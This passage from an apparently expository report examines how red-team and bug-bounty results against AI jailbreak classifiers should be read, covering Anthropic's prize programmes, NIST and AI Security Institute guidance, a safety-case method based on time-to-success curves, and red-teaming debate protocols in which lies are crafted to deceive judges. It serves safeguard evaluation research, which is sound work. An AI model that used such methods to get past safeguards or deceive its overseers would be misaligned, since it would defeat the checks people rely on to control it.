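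Results for the two-stage version depended on the kind of attacker. Nobody in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that defences that once worked have typically failed when attackers adapted to them.

### Self-selection, duplicated effort and weak prizes

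People who join a prize programme are not a random sample of the people who might attack a system. Anthropic screened its applicants partly for ethical judgment, which is sensible but excludes some of the people it most wants to stop. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a successor programme, started in May 2025, that also invited people after they applied. Some experts won't apply because they have better-paid work or don't want to accept the terms. Some people may join for the free access to a model, so Cunningham and colleagues counted only attempts by users whose messages the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time.

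Successful attackers may also keep quiet. Someone who finds a jailbreak can use it, sell it or save it for a later contest, so an unclaimed prize doesn't prove that nobody succeeded.

Participants who work separately often repeat each other's work. Suppose each of the 183 active participants in the first programme had spent 20 hours trying the same well-known tricks. That would have used 3,660 of the 4,720 hours, leaving about six hours per person for anything new. Sharing notes would reduce the duplication, but a prize for the first success gives people a reason to keep their ideas secret. Organisers could instead publish failed approaches, or pay for useful partial findings and pass them on.

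The prizes may also have been too small. The first programme paid about $20 for each estimated hour of work, and the public challenge about $15. Those are low rates for security experts, although many participants probably also wanted recognition or enjoyed the problem. If someone values their time at $100 an hour and thinks they have a one-in-ten chance of winning $35,000, their expected prize is $3,500, which justifies at most 35 hours of work on financial grounds alone. An unclaimed prize may therefore rule out weaknesses that are quick to find, but it is weak evidence against one that takes 100 hours to find.

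The payment rules matter as well as the amount. Sharma and colleagues note that participants got paid once their answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack. The later programmes paid more for universal jailbreaks than for narrow ones, and added 5% for each further answer that was at least three-quarters as detailed as the unguarded model's.

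### Matching the red team to the adversary

The second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that developers compare their red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the attackers they are worried about. If the red team falls short, the developer should give it more resources or make its task easier, for example by granting extra access to the model or dividing the work into parts. The red team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and the developer should document the team's composition, access and time. NIST also advises choosing people who are independent of the developer and have no incentive to fail.

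The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out a five-step process. Developers state what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers they have in mind, and describe the safeguards. They then gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that outside organisations collect or review the evidence. Reassessment matters because a red team's failure to defeat the safeguards is evidence only about attacks known at the time.

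Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of risk. They assume the adversary is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Red-team members must be more competent on average than such a novice and have competitive resources and good incentives. Each member produces a curve showing how many harmful requests they have fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer combines the curves and compares the time needed to fulfil harmful requests with the time novices would be willing to spend.

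Their method also allows for banned accounts. A real attacker may lose an account after repeated suspicious requests, but banning red-team members would waste their time. The developer therefore lets them continue and adds the estimated effort of getting a new account to their recorded hours. A separate team measures that effort.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends giving the red team extra advantages because a malicious person might put in much more effort than the team does. The team could have full knowledge of the safeguards, or the developer could loosen them for the test. The team should also be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that it doesn't share their blind spots. It is hard to know how large an advantage is enough. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, one tool cut the time to success by 35% to 41%, but nobody has a comparable figure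 for how far full knowledge of a safeguard makes up for having a tenth of an attacker's hours.

Matching the red team's skill to the real adversary's is even harder in oversight experiments. A developer can hire people who are more skilled than a novice, but not people who argue better than a model that surpasses every human debater. NIST acknowledges that organisations may be unable to simulate a malicious person's resources and expertise accurately, and the gap widens when the adversary is a more capable model. Adding the strongest available models to the red team would help, as would letting them test drafts on a copy of the judge.

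Oversight researchers could also measure time to success. They could keep the honest debater fixed, let a red team return to the same story as often as it liked, and bring in a new group of judges for each attempt. A judge may choose the wrong answer by chance, so a lie should count as a success only if it deceives most of the group. The hours spent per successful lie, including the hours of everyone who failed, would measure how hard the protocol is to defeat.
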